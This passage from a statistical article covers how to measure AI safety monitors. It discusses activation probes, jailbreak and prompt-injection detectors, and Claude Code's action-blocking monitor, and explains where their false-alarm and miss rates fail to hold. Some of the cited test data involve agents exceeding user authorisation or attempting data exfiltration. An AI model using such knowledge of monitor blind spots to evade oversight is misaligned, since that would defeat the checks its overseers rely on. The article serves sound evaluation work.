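If the observed scores give too little information about the tail, the developer can assume a shape for it. The strongest assumption is that benign and attack scores are both normal. The developer then estimates two means and two standard deviations and calculates ROC(α) from them.

With 500 benign runs and a 1% target, a threshold set at the benign mean plus 2.326 standard deviations adds an error of about 2.4 percentage points to the detection rate in the running example, compared with 4.7 for a threshold set by rank. Setting the threshold by rank would require nearly four times as many benign runs to reach the same precision.

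The drawback of the normal formula is bias when the benign scores have a heavier tail than a normal distribution. Suppose the scores follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like the normal but produces more extreme values. The formula would then give a true FPR of 1.5% for a 1% target, and 0.52% for a 0.1% target. The error grows from a factor of 1.5 to about five as the target becomes stricter, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

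Dowd and colleagues found that the coverage of their interval for the normal model fell near the ends of the ROC curve, even when the scores were normal. A likely reason is that the interval's standard error accounts for error in the estimated means but not in the estimated standard deviations. At a 1% FPR, error in the benign standard deviation adds about 2.7 times as much variance to the threshold as error in the benign mean.

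The binormal model can be fitted from ranks and doesn't require the scores themselves to be normal. In Dowd and colleagues' simulations, the rank-based version had little bias even when the scores were exponential. They also fitted four models to antibody levels in transplant patients and healthy people, and only the band from the rank-based binormal model contained almost all of the observed ROC curve. But a binormal curve has only two parameters, and most of the data that determine them come from FPRs far above 1%.

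Rufibach (2011), in *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates*, makes the weaker assumption that each group's density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is a concave function. This allows skewed distributions but rules out two peaks and very heavy tails. Rufibach fits a log-concave density to each group and refits both in every bootstrap resample. In simulations with 20 or 100 people per group, the intervals had practically the same coverage as BTII at FPRs of 10% to 70% and were shorter on average. At a 90% FPR, where the true detection rate was 95% or higher, BTII performed very badly in two of the six settings and Rufibach's interval did better.

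Two details limit this method's use for a strict alarm. Like the bootstrap, the basic version can't place a threshold beyond the sample, because it gives zero probability to any score above the largest one observed. Rufibach finds that the fitted curve remains competitive when tails are moderately too heavy, but measures its error as an average over 100 evenly spaced FPRs between 0 and 1, which a serious error at FPRs below 1% would barely affect.

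### One point or the whole curve

All the intervals so far are pointwise, meaning each is designed to cover the true detection rate at one FPR chosen in advance. Software often joins a series of pointwise intervals into a shaded region around the ROC curve. In their example, Robin and colleagues compute an interval at every fifth percentage point of specificity and connect the ends. The resulting region is not guaranteed to contain the whole true curve with 95% confidence, though readers may easily assume that it is.

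A simultaneous band is designed to contain the whole curve over a stated range of FPRs. Li and Yu (2026), in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, construct one for randomised experiments, where the curve compares the outcomes of treated and untreated people. They simulate the largest distance between the estimated and true curves, measured in standard errors, and use the 95th percentile of that distance in place of 1.96. In their simulations, pointwise intervals at five FPRs each had roughly 95% coverage, but all five contained the true values at once less than 95% of the time. The simultaneous bands had at least 95% coverage. In their application to a study of online learning in Ecuador, the band is about 1.5 times as wide as the pointwise intervals.

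A developer who fixes a 1% target before seeing the results needs only a pointwise interval. One who picks the FPR where detection seems best on the ROC curve needs a simultaneous band or a new attack sample. If there are only a few candidate targets, it is simpler, and sufficient, to use pointwise intervals with a higher confidence level. For targets of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, three 98.3% intervals are all correct with at least 95% confidence if each has its stated coverage, whereas three 95% intervals guarantee only 85%.

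Confidence bands for the ROC curve are hardest to construct at the low false positive rates (FPRs) where monitors operate, because the curve's slope may be unbounded there. Li and Yu's band for the Ecuador study starts at an FPR of 5%, and they use a separate method for smaller values.

### Choosing the cutoff on the test sample

Choosing a favourable cutoff after seeing the data also biases the estimate itself. In a resampling study of the PHQ-9, a questionnaire for detecting depression, choosing the cutoff on the test sample inflated the estimated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants.

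Chang and colleagues' simulations show a similar bias in Youden's index, the largest difference between the detection rate and the FPR at any cutoff. When the true index was 0.3, a nonparametric method overstated it by about 18%, or five percentage points, with 100 people per group, and by 9% or 10% with 300. With 100 per group, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, even though the bootstrap repeated the search for the best cutoff in every resample. Repeating the search shows how much the result varies, but each search still favours cutoffs that do well by chance, as the original search did.

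Setting the threshold on benign runs alone avoids this bias because the attack scores aren't used to choose it. Other choices, such as which monitor to use, can reintroduce the bias. If a developer tests five equally good monitors on separate sets of 40 attacks, and each has a true detection rate of 80%, the best of the five measured rates will average about 87%. Testing all five on the same attacks would usually reduce the bias, since they would tend to catch the same runs, but wouldn't remove it.

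### From medical samples to a strict alarm

Most of these simulations used small samples and lenient FPRs because medical studies do. The table compares the simulations' designs with two possible monitor studies.

| Study | Controls or benign runs | FPRs tested | Expected number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Qin | 20 to 50 | 10% to 20% | 2 to 10 |
| Dowd and colleagues | 30 to 60 | 0.27% to 41% | 0.08 to 25 |
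| Rufibach | 20 to 100 | 10% to 90% | 2 to 90 |
| Chang and colleagues | 100 to 500 | 20% | 20 to 100 |
| Li and Yu (tail method) | 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.4% to 8% | 13 to 230 |
| Monitor with a 1% target | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Monitor with a 0.1% target | 500 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

Li and Yu come closest to a strict alarm in FPR and sample size. Their tail method estimates the slope by comparing detection at α with detection at α/2:

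s ≈ (R̂(α)/α) · log(R̂(α)/R̂(α/2))/log 2.

Intervals using this slope had coverage of at least 95% at every FPR Li and Yu tried. When they estimated the slope from the two groups' densities instead, coverage fell as low as 85%, even with 5,000 controls, which supports Zhou and Qin's warning about Linnet's interval. For the normal model in the running example, the tail formula gives a slope of 11.7 at a 1% FPR, fairly close to the true 10.5. But the curves in Li and Yu's tail simulations lie near the diagonal, with detection rates of only 1% to 11%, and a useful monitor's curve is far steeper. Their simulations also had at least 13 controls above the threshold, while the running example has five.

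The relative error in the realised FPR depends mainly on the number of benign runs expected above the threshold, so that number is probably a better guide than the FPR itself. It is five both for 500 benign runs at a 1% target and for Zhou and Qin's samples of 50 at 10%, where BTII had 94.9% coverage for a test with 80% sensitivity. The threshold error in their setting was about 6.8 percentage points, larger than the 4.7 in the running example. BTII or the percentile bootstrap should therefore work reasonably well for the running example, though none of these studies simulated a monitor of that kind.

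For a 0.1% target with 500 benign runs, however, the nearest settings are Dowd and colleagues' samples of 30 at 2.15% and 60 at 0.27%, where the bootstrap had 84% and 40% coverage. The bracketing interval stays valid, but its lower limit would be zero because the developer can't be confident that any of the 500 scores lies above the true threshold. If the developer allows the same 1.25% error as before when bounding the threshold, they would need about 4,400 benign runs to get a lower limit above zero, however many attacks the monitor catches.

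## Evaluations of working monitors with locked thresholds

The simulations above draw calibration and test data from the same distributions, so sampling is the only source of error. In evaluations of real monitors, the distributions may differ. In several recent evaluations, the false-alarm rate on new benign data was roughly two to fifteen times the target, which sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain.

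### Four settings with certified thresholds

Gao set each threshold by the certification rule described earlier, at 95% confidence. The monitors are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input.

The monitor has a different task in each of the four settings. In Models Under Pressure (MUP), it must recognise high-stakes inputs. In the LASR data, it predicts whether a model will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output, and in ST-WebAgentBench, whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task. The table gives the results for the monitor that uses activations alone.

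| Setting | Benign units for calibration | FPR budget | Rank of the threshold | Certified upper bound | Realised FPR on test data | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | 69 | 5% | Largest | 4.2% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| MUP | 69 | 10% | 3rd | 8.8% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| LASR | 372 | 5% | 12th | 4.8% | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| LASR | 372 | 10% | 28th | 9.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 5% | 2nd | 4.7% | 0% | 5.3% |
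| AgentDojo | 100 | 10% | 5th | 8.9% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 5% or 10% | None | None | No threshold | No threshold |

In the first two settings, the false alarm rates were consistent with the theory. A threshold set at the 28th-largest of 372 benign scores has an average FPR of 7.5%. The monitor flagged 8.7% of the benign test requests, which is an ordinary difference for a sample of that size.

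The MUP threshold was the largest of 69 benign scores. A threshold set this way has an average FPR of 1.4%, well below the 5% limit. The 50% detection rate is therefore closer to a rate at 1% FPR than to one at 5%, and a larger calibration sample would probably have allowed a lower threshold.

No setting reached Gao's 80% detection standard at both budgets, but some misses were clearer than others. The 64% detection rate mentioned earlier for high-stakes inputs came from a combined monitor, which uses both text features and activations. The rates printed for MUP are all multiples of 1/302, so this rate is 194 of 302. Its Clopper-Pearson interval is about 59% to 70%, entirely below 80%. In LASR at the 10% budget, the combined monitor detected 78.2%, or 384 of 491 by the same reasoning. The interval for that rate is about 74% to 82%, so the true rate could be above 80%.

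### AgentDojo's false alarms

In AgentDojo, the agent attempted each case ten times with different random seeds. Attempts at the same case are not independent, so Gao counted cases rather than attempts. A case raises a false alarm if any of its safe attempts exceeds the threshold, and it counts as detected if any of its unsafe attempts exceeds it. Of the 82 cases in the test data, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

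At the 10% budget, 3.7 false alarms were expected in 75 benign cases. The monitor produced 14, or 18.7%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 10.6% to 29.3%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the beta-binomial probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.0017. This probability accounts for chance variation in the calibration sample.

The table has six thresholds for the activation monitor, and the chance that at least one would give a result this extreme is still only about 1%. Dependence between cases is a more serious worry. Gao put different user tasks in the calibration and test data, and if several cases built on one user task tend to raise alarms together, 14 alarms would be more likely than calculated. A changed population is hard to distinguish from a few unlucky tasks, but either way the certified 8.9% bound didn't hold for the new tasks.

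The monitor detected 20 of 38 attacks (52.6%) at this threshold, with an interval of 36% to 69%. This interval supports claim A, about the alarm as locked. Reporting the result as 52.6% detection at 10% FPR would be wrong, because the alarm went off on 18.7% of the benign cases. The two rates are also not independent, because 31 cases appear in both counts, so multiplying their confidence levels would not give a valid joint claim.

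The 5% budget put the threshold at the second-largest benign score. At that threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms in 75 benign cases (upper limit 4.8%) but detected only 2 of the 38 cases it should have caught (interval 0.6% to 17.8%). The other threshold is three ranks lower in the calibration sample. Moving to it raised detection from 5% to 53% and false alarms from 0% to 19%, so many test scores of both kinds lay between the two thresholds. A few different benign cases near the top of the calibration sample could therefore have produced a very different detection rate.

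Another version of the probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, ranked individual attempts well overall (AUC 0.92) but detected none of the 38 attacks at the 5% budget.

### Changing the number of attempts

The choice of ten attempts also affected the result. Gao repeated the analysis with the first one, three and five attempts, setting a new certified threshold each time. The results below are for a monitor that uses only the visible text. The analysis also covered the combined monitor, but not one that uses only activations.

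| Attempts per case | Benign test cases | Attack test cases | FPR and detection, 5% budget | FPR and detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 14 | 0% and 35.7% | 8.8% and 64.3% |
| 3 | 55 | 31 | 3.6% and 19.4% | 12.7% and 74.2% |
| 5 | 66 | 33 | 1.5% and 9.1% | 12.1% and 66.7% |
| 10 | 75 | 38 | 2.7% and 5.3% | 20.0% and 57.9% |

At the 5% budget, detection fell steadily as the number of attempts grew, probably because a benign case's score is the highest among its safe attempts, so more attempts raise the threshold. The combined monitor also did best with one attempt, detecting 14.3% of attacks, but only 2.6% with ten.

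The figures for one attempt and for ten attempts estimate different quantities. The first describe an agent that tries each task once, and the second describe an agent that may retry up to nine times. A developer can't apply the ten-attempt result to a system without retries.

The samples are also too small to measure the trend well. The 35.7% for one attempt is 5 of 14 attacks, with an interval of 13% to 65%. Gao also tried each of the ten seeds by itself. Only four had enough benign calibration cases to certify a 5% threshold. All ten had enough at the 10% budget, but the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 4.8% to 94.4% across them.

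### Too few benign runs, overlapping scores or a changed population

Gao separates three reasons why an alarm may fail, and they need different remedies.

One problem is a lack of benign runs. In ST-WebAgentBench, even setting the threshold at the largest of the 23 benign scores certifies only an FPR of at most 12.2%. The monitor ranked test cases fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87, but it had no threshold, so its zero false alarms don't count as a success. A developer can discover this problem before scoring any test data.

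Detection can also fall short because benign and attack scores overlap too much. In LASR, the activation monitor detected only 74.8% of refusals at the 5% budget, even when Gao dropped the certification requirement and used the ordinary sample threshold. At the 10% budget, the same change raised detection to 81.3% but also raised the FPR to 11.4%. Certification therefore caused part of the shortfall at 10%, while overlapping scores were the main cause at 5%.

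A better monitor might separate overlapping scores, which more calibration data can't do. In an exploratory test, Gao trained the LASR monitor to rank well specifically at FPRs below 10%. Its overall AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% FPR budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at 5% reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

The remaining reason is that the benign population can change between calibration and use, which is Gao's explanation for AgentDojo. This can happen without any new kind of task. AgentDojo groups its tasks into suites, and at the 5% budget both of the text monitor's false alarms came from the suite based on the messaging service Slack. The monitor's FPR was 14.3% in that suite and 2.7% overall. If most benign runs in deployment came from that suite, the overall FPR would rise even if the monitor and each suite stayed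 the same.

Intervals can reveal the first two problems. An upper bound on the FPR that exceeds the budget indicates too few benign runs, and a detection interval entirely below the required rate indicates that the monitor is too weak at that threshold. An interval computed from the calibration sample can't reveal a changed population, because the calculation assumes the population is the same. The 8.9% bound in AgentDojo was correct for the calibration population, and only the 75 new benign cases revealed the problem. The interval from those new cases also describes only the population they came from.

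Gao's study shows that these failures occur but does not measure how common they are. It has a single author and small samples. The MUP and LASR analyses are retrospective, since results on those benchmarks were already known. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, although detection on the other 762 was nearly as high, at 70.7% and 76.6% for the two budgets. For the other two settings, AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, Gao fixed the methods before generating the test data and kept failed runs in the record. Both fell just short of a sample size Gao had set in advance, with 38 attack cases instead of 40 in AgentDojo and 28 benign test units instead of 29 in ST-WebAgentBench. Both also used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model.

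### Thresholds on new benign data

Other evaluations give stronger evidence that benign populations change, because they use larger samples.

In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) set a monitor's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate on 393 benign rounds of communication between AI agents. This set excluded rounds whose text repeated earlier data, but the test used all 1,024 rounds, including repeats. The monitor raised false alarms on 14.06% of them, whereas sampling error in both sets would normally keep the observed rate between roughly 3% and 8%. Another monitor, calibrated and tested on the same two sets, had a false alarm rate of 4.0%. The effect of a change in population between calibration and testing therefore depends on what the monitor measures.

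Public prompt collections differ in the same way. Karne set the 1% thresholds on WildChat, a collection of user prompts, and sampling error would rarely push their true FPR above about 1.2%. On LMSYS-Chat, another collection of real user prompts, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts. Restoring a 1% rate there required much stricter thresholds, which missed more attacks. In one comparison, a probe went from missing 259 of 344 harmful requests to missing 328.

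Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this more systematically with detectors for jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied them to 500 real user prompts. For the detector called MTK, the FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four language models. They calculate that chance could plausibly raise the FPR to about 9%. Calibrating on equally small samples of real user prompts produced fewer false alarms than calibrating on Dolly, so the size of the calibration sample doesn't explain the difference.

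The extra false alarms had made detection look much better than it was at the intended FPR. On Llama-2, MTK's mean detection rate over twelve jailbreak families was 96.5% with the Dolly threshold. It fell to 57.0% with a threshold set on about 1,000 real user prompts, which gave an FPR close to 5%.

The detection rate can be very uncertain even when the threshold is set on the right population. For one jailbreak family on Llama-2, MTK detected 11.4% of 500 prompts at a measured FPR of 5.4% and all 500 at 7.6%, so the ROC curve has an average slope of about 40 between those points. A plug-in interval for 11.4% of 500 is about 9% to 15%, but it treats the threshold as fixed. A threshold set on 1,000 benign prompts with a 5% target can easily have a true FPR from 3.7% to 6.4%. On a curve this steep, another calibration sample could have given a very different detection rate.

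A monitor's scores can also change while the benign prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fixed a probe and its 1% threshold, then updated the language model whose activations the probe reads. In 18 tests with public models, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

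False alarms increased most when the probe moved from the base version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions. Its FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and detection rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. A developer who tracked only detection would have seen an apparent improvement. An update between two later versions of Mistral cut the FPR to about a twentieth of its former value and lowered detection from 73.8% to 36.5%.

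A developer who has kept the benign prompts can easily correct for this kind of change. Shire and Kim scored stored or fresh benign prompts with the updated model and set the threshold again. This returned the FPR to its target in all nine tests of their first phase, without any new labels.

### Sample sizes and intervals in current evaluations

Some developers choose a threshold without fixing an FPR in advance. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on validation data, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. They deliberately use different kinds of data for validation and testing, so their test results include the effect of a change in population.

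The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, 6.7% of short benign questions about security and 11.5% of longer benign conversations about it. It missed between 2.4% and 42.5% of attacks, depending on the type. The main table of results has no error bars, and some of the test sets are small. All the rates for the longer benign conversations are multiples of 1/61, so 11.5% is probably 7 of 61, with a confidence interval of 5% to 22%. Kramár and colleagues test whether their probe designs differ significantly by resampling training runs with different random seeds. This helps to decide which design is better, but it doesn't measure how precisely the test data estimate a probe's error rates.

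Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for a monitor in Claude Code, a commercial programming agent. The monitor decides whether to block an action before the agent takes it. It gives a yes-or-no verdict, so there is no numerical threshold to calibrate. The monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use at Anthropic. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data.

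Anthropic reports no intervals. The sample of 10,000 ordinary actions is large enough to put the false positive rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.5%. If the reported 17% miss rate means that the monitor missed 9 of 52 actions, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 30%. Anthropic also used those 52 actions to tune the monitor's first stage, so the measured miss rate may be too low, and an interval would not correct for this.

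A later report, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), has a much larger sample. The monitor blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The binomial interval is about 87% to 91%, assuming the commands were independent. The report gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison, so it supports only claim A. In a separate exercise, Anthropic strengthened the monitor using attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but those figures combine the unseen attacks with the ones used to strengthen the monitor.

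Even a precise interval applies only to the kinds of action tested. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of the same product, examined 253 actions from tasks where the user's intention was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found a significantly higher miss rate than the company had reported, partly because the monitor did not check some file edits.

The table compares how these evaluations report their samples and intervals.

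| Evaluation | Benign data used to set the threshold | Attack data | Interval for detection | Threshold set on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, AgentDojo | 100 cases | 38 cases | Clopper-Pearson | Yes |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | 200 or about 1,000 prompts | 19 to 500 prompts per family | Bootstrap | Yes |
| Shire and Kim | 1,000 or 5,000 prompts | 2,000 or 4,000 prompts | Resampling of benign splits and attacks | Yes |
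| Pandey and colleagues | 393 filtered rounds | 1,024 rounds | For AUC only | Yes |
| Kramár and colleagues | Validation data that also include attacks | Five types of attack | Not in the main table | Yes, from different sources |
| Anthropic, first report | No numerical threshold | 52 real and 1,000 synthetic actions | None | Tuned partly on the 52 real actions |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | No numerical threshold | 1,053 commands | None | Not stated |

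Most of these evaluations keep calibration and test data separate, which is enough for claim A but not for claim B. Shire and Kim come close to an interval for claim B. They split their benign prompts into calibration and test sets 1,000 times, set a new threshold each time, and also resample the attack prompts. Their detection intervals are somewhat too narrow because every split uses the same pool of benign prompts. In their first phase, each calibration sample contains a third of the 3,000 prompts in the pool, so the variance of the thresholds is only about two-thirds of what fresh samples would give.

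*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of activation probes as risk detectors, uses Clopper-Pearson intervals for simple detection rates and bootstrap intervals for several other measures. For one measure based on cross-validation, it states that the intervals treat the fitted thresholds as fixed and so leave out the variation from refitting them.

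## Studies of dependent data: repeated runs and shared sources

The intervals derived so far assume that runs are independent draws from their population, but in many agent evaluations they aren't. A developer with 40 benign tasks may run the agent ten times on each and report 400 benign runs. If one of those tasks legitimately involves reading password files, the monitor will probably give all ten of its runs a high score, so the last nine add little information. The same problem affects attack runs when they come from eight templates with five variants each, because a monitor that misses one variant will often miss the other four.

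If a claim covers only those 40 tasks, each repeated run counts as a full observation. But safety claims are usually meant to cover new tasks and attacks, and for those claims the number of tasks or templates matters more than the number of runs.

### Effective sample size

Suppose the m attack runs come in groups of g. Record each run as 1 if the monitor catches it and 0 if not, and let ρ be the correlation between two runs in the same group. Each run has g − 1 partners, so the variance of the measured detection rate is

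Var(D̂) = [D(1 − D)/m] · [1 + (g − 1)ρ].

The second factor is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing m by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

For 40 attack runs in eight groups of five, one group per template, with a within-group correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 and the effective sample size is about 13. If the monitor catches 32 of the 40, the standard error is 11.0 percentage points instead of 6.3. The Wilson interval, with 13.3 in place of 40, runs from 53% to 93% instead of from 65% to 90%. Writing more variants of the same templates would add little, because as the groups grow, the effective sample size approaches the number of groups divided by the correlation, which is 8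 / 0.5 = 16. One attack from each of 16 templates would therefore give at least as much information as any number of variants of the original eight.

A 95% interval that ignores the grouping is too narrow by a factor of √(design effect). By the same reasoning as for the plug-in interval, its coverage should be about 2Φ(1.96/√(design effect)) − 1.

| Correlation within a group | 400 runs from 40 tasks: effective size | Coverage of a "95%" interval | 40 runs from 8 templates: effective size | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
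|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 211 | 84% | 29 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 108 | 69% | 18 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 73 | 60% | 13 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 49 | 51% | 10 | 66% |

### How large the correlation is in practice

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two search agents 64 times on each of the roughly 160 validation questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The correlation in success between runs of the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the agent and the difficulty level. If alarms were equally correlated, 400 runs from 40 tasks would provide as much information as 50 to 107 independent runs.

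Alarms at a strict threshold may well be less correlated than the scores themselves. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed and the scores from two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between their alarms is then 0.33 if half of all runs raise an alarm, but only 0.12 if 1% do. The design effect therefore has to be estimated at the threshold in use, which is hard when only about five benign runs score above it.

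With these figures, if the 500 benign runs in the running example came from 50 tasks and the 40 attack runs from eight templates, the threshold error would rise from 4.7 to 6.7 points and the attack error from 6.3 to 11.0. The combined standard error would rise from 7.9 to 12.9 points.

Variants of a template are much like the questions in MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats each of 250 questions in ten languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error of a model's score 1.9 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text, the standard error became 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave about as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions would.

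When the total number of runs is fixed, more tasks with fewer runs each is the better design. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance into a part that shrinks as the number of tasks grows and a part that shrinks as the total number of runs grows. In their example, where tasks differ a good deal, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. However, they also recommend a confidence interval whose standard error is calculated by dividing by the total number of runs, which repeats the mistake they warn against in the rest of the paper.

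### Resampling whole groups

The cluster bootstrap handles grouped data by drawing groups instead of single runs. For claim B, it follows the two-sample bootstrap, including setting a new threshold for each resample, but it draws benign tasks with all their runs and attack templates with all their variants.

For claim A the threshold is fixed, so only the attack templates need resampling. If some tasks supply both benign and attack runs, both samples have to use the same draw of tasks, because a task that the monitor scores highly raises both the threshold and the detection count.

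Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, analyzed data from both eyes of 100 premature infants, nine of whom had one diseased eye and one healthy eye. They sorted the infants by number of diseased eyes and resampled infants within each category. The resulting interval for sensitivity was 23.9 percentage points wide, compared with 22.4 for an exact interval that ignored the pairing. The difference is small partly because groups of two can at most double the variance, and partly because exact intervals are wider than necessary. A normal approximation that also ignored the pairing gave an interval 20.7 points wide.

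Ignoring dependence lowers coverage more when the groups are larger. In *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 subjects with six observations each and built intervals for the area under the ROC curve. When each subject was always healthy or always infected and the correlation within a subject was 0.45, the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples single observations, had 74% to 75% coverage. At a correlation of 0.98, its coverage was 55% to 57%. The formula above predicts 72% and 58%. The cluster bootstrap's coverage stayed at about 94% throughout. A hierarchical version, which also resamples observations within each drawn subject, gave intervals that were too wide when the correlation was small, with coverage of about 99%.

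pROC, the software package that supplied the earlier haemorrhage example, resamples single observations, according to Pang and colleagues. A developer with repeated runs would therefore have to write the resampling step separately.

### Too few groups

The cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of groups, and eight attack templates are too few. Suppose the monitor catches 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 0 of the five variants of each template, or 32 of 40 in all. Miller's clustered standard error, which sums the deviations from the overall rate within each group before squaring them, is then 11.2 percentage points. Four-fifths of that variance comes from the one template the monitor always missed. If nobody had thought of that template, the detection rate would have been 32 of 35, or 91%, with a clustered standard error of just under four points. That is smaller than the ordinary binomial standard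 error, so the data would have shown no sign of a grouping problem.

About a third of bootstrap resamples leave out the missed template too. The bootstrap variance is also too small on average. With G equal groups, it is (G − 1)/G of the correct value, which is 12.5% too small for eight groups.

Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, simulated trials that assign whole clusters of patients, such as clinics, to one of two treatments. With 6 to 24 clusters per treatment, bootstrap intervals had 86.4% to 93.8% coverage, while intervals based on a clustered standard error had 93.5% to 94.8%. They conclude that 24 clusters per treatment is probably the minimum for considering the bootstrap. *GYROval* cites a stricter rule of thumb of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors. Flynn and Peters studied skewed costs, not yes-or-no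 detections, so neither number applies exactly, but eight clusters is well below both.

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals for small evaluations of language models with grouped questions. With few questions, the ordinary normal-theory interval and its clustered version both fell short of their stated coverage. A Bayesian model reached its stated coverage by giving each group its own success rate and estimating how much those rates vary. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian interval because the data were simulated from the prior it assumes. In tests with other priors, its coverage generally remained at least as good as that of the normal-theory intervals.

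When a monitor catches every attack, a lower bound on its detection rate D can be calculated without modelling the correlation between variants of the same template. Suppose it catches all 40 variants of eight templates. The probability of catching every variant of a given template is at most D, so the probability of a perfect score is at most D⁸, which gives a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/8) = 68.8%. The bound for 40 independent attacks was 92.8%.

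The developer also has to decide what counts as a group, because runs belong to tasks and tasks may belong to a suite with shared tools and files. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to regression with grouped data, warns that grouping too finely leads to far too many false findings, and that the problem gets worse as the number of observations per group grows. Grouping too coarsely wastes information and leaves few groups, which tends to make standard errors too small. One cautious rule is to compute the standard error at each level and use the largest.

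### Face matching, where one person appears in many comparisons

Sometimes the groups overlap. If a developer inserts each of eight attack templates into each of ten tasks, a run shares its template with some runs and its task with others. The most detailed study of a similar problem is *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023), which examines face recognition systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. The false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts as a match, corresponds to a monitor's FPR. The false rejection rate (FRR), the share of same-person pairs that it rejects, corresponds to the rate of missed attacks.

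They simulated 50 identities with five images each and compared every possible pair, which gives 500 same-person pairs and 30,625 different-person pairs. Write Y₁₂ for the average error over the pairs formed by persons 1 and 2. With G people,

Var(estimated FAR) = [2/(G(G − 1))] · Var(Y₁₂) + [4(G − 2)/(G(G − 1))] · Cov(Y₁₂, Y₁₃).

The covariance arises because person 1 appears in both comparisons. The first term shrinks as the number of pairs of people grows, but the second shrinks only as the number of people grows, so the second term eventually dominates. An interval that treated all 30,625 comparisons as independent therefore had lower coverage as the simulated data sets grew.

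Their preferred method estimates this variance from the data and converts it into an effective sample size:

N* = p̂(1 − p̂)/(estimated variance of p̂),

where p̂ is the measured error rate. They then put N* into the Wilson formula. When there are no errors, both parts of the fraction are zero, so N* has a minimum of G for the FRR and about G/2 for the FAR. With 50 people and no false rejections, the interval runs from 0% to 7.1%, as it would for 50 independent trials.

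They compared this with several bootstraps. The vertex bootstrap draws people with replacement and keeps every comparison among those drawn. If someone is drawn more than once, it uses the overall FAR for comparisons between the copies. The double-or-nothing bootstrap randomly gives each person a weight of 0 or 2 and weights each comparison by the product of the two people's weights. Both worked well when error rates were high enough. Two older methods, including one that draws people but keeps their comparisons with everyone in the data, gave intervals for the FAR that were too narrow at every rate tested.

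When error rates were near zero, only the adjusted Wilson interval kept its coverage across the simulations. At an FRR of 0.1%, the 500 same-person pairs contain an average of 0.5 errors, so at least half of the simulated data sets have none, and their bootstrap intervals collapse to zero. At a FAR of 0.1%, the vertex and double-or-nothing bootstraps gave intervals too wide to be useful.

The adjusted Wilson interval did less well on real police photographs. It was still better than the bootstraps near zero, but all the methods had low coverage at an FRR of 1%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that photographs taken on the same day may share a camera, background or lighting, which would make different people's images dependent. Grouping by person can't correct for dependence between people.

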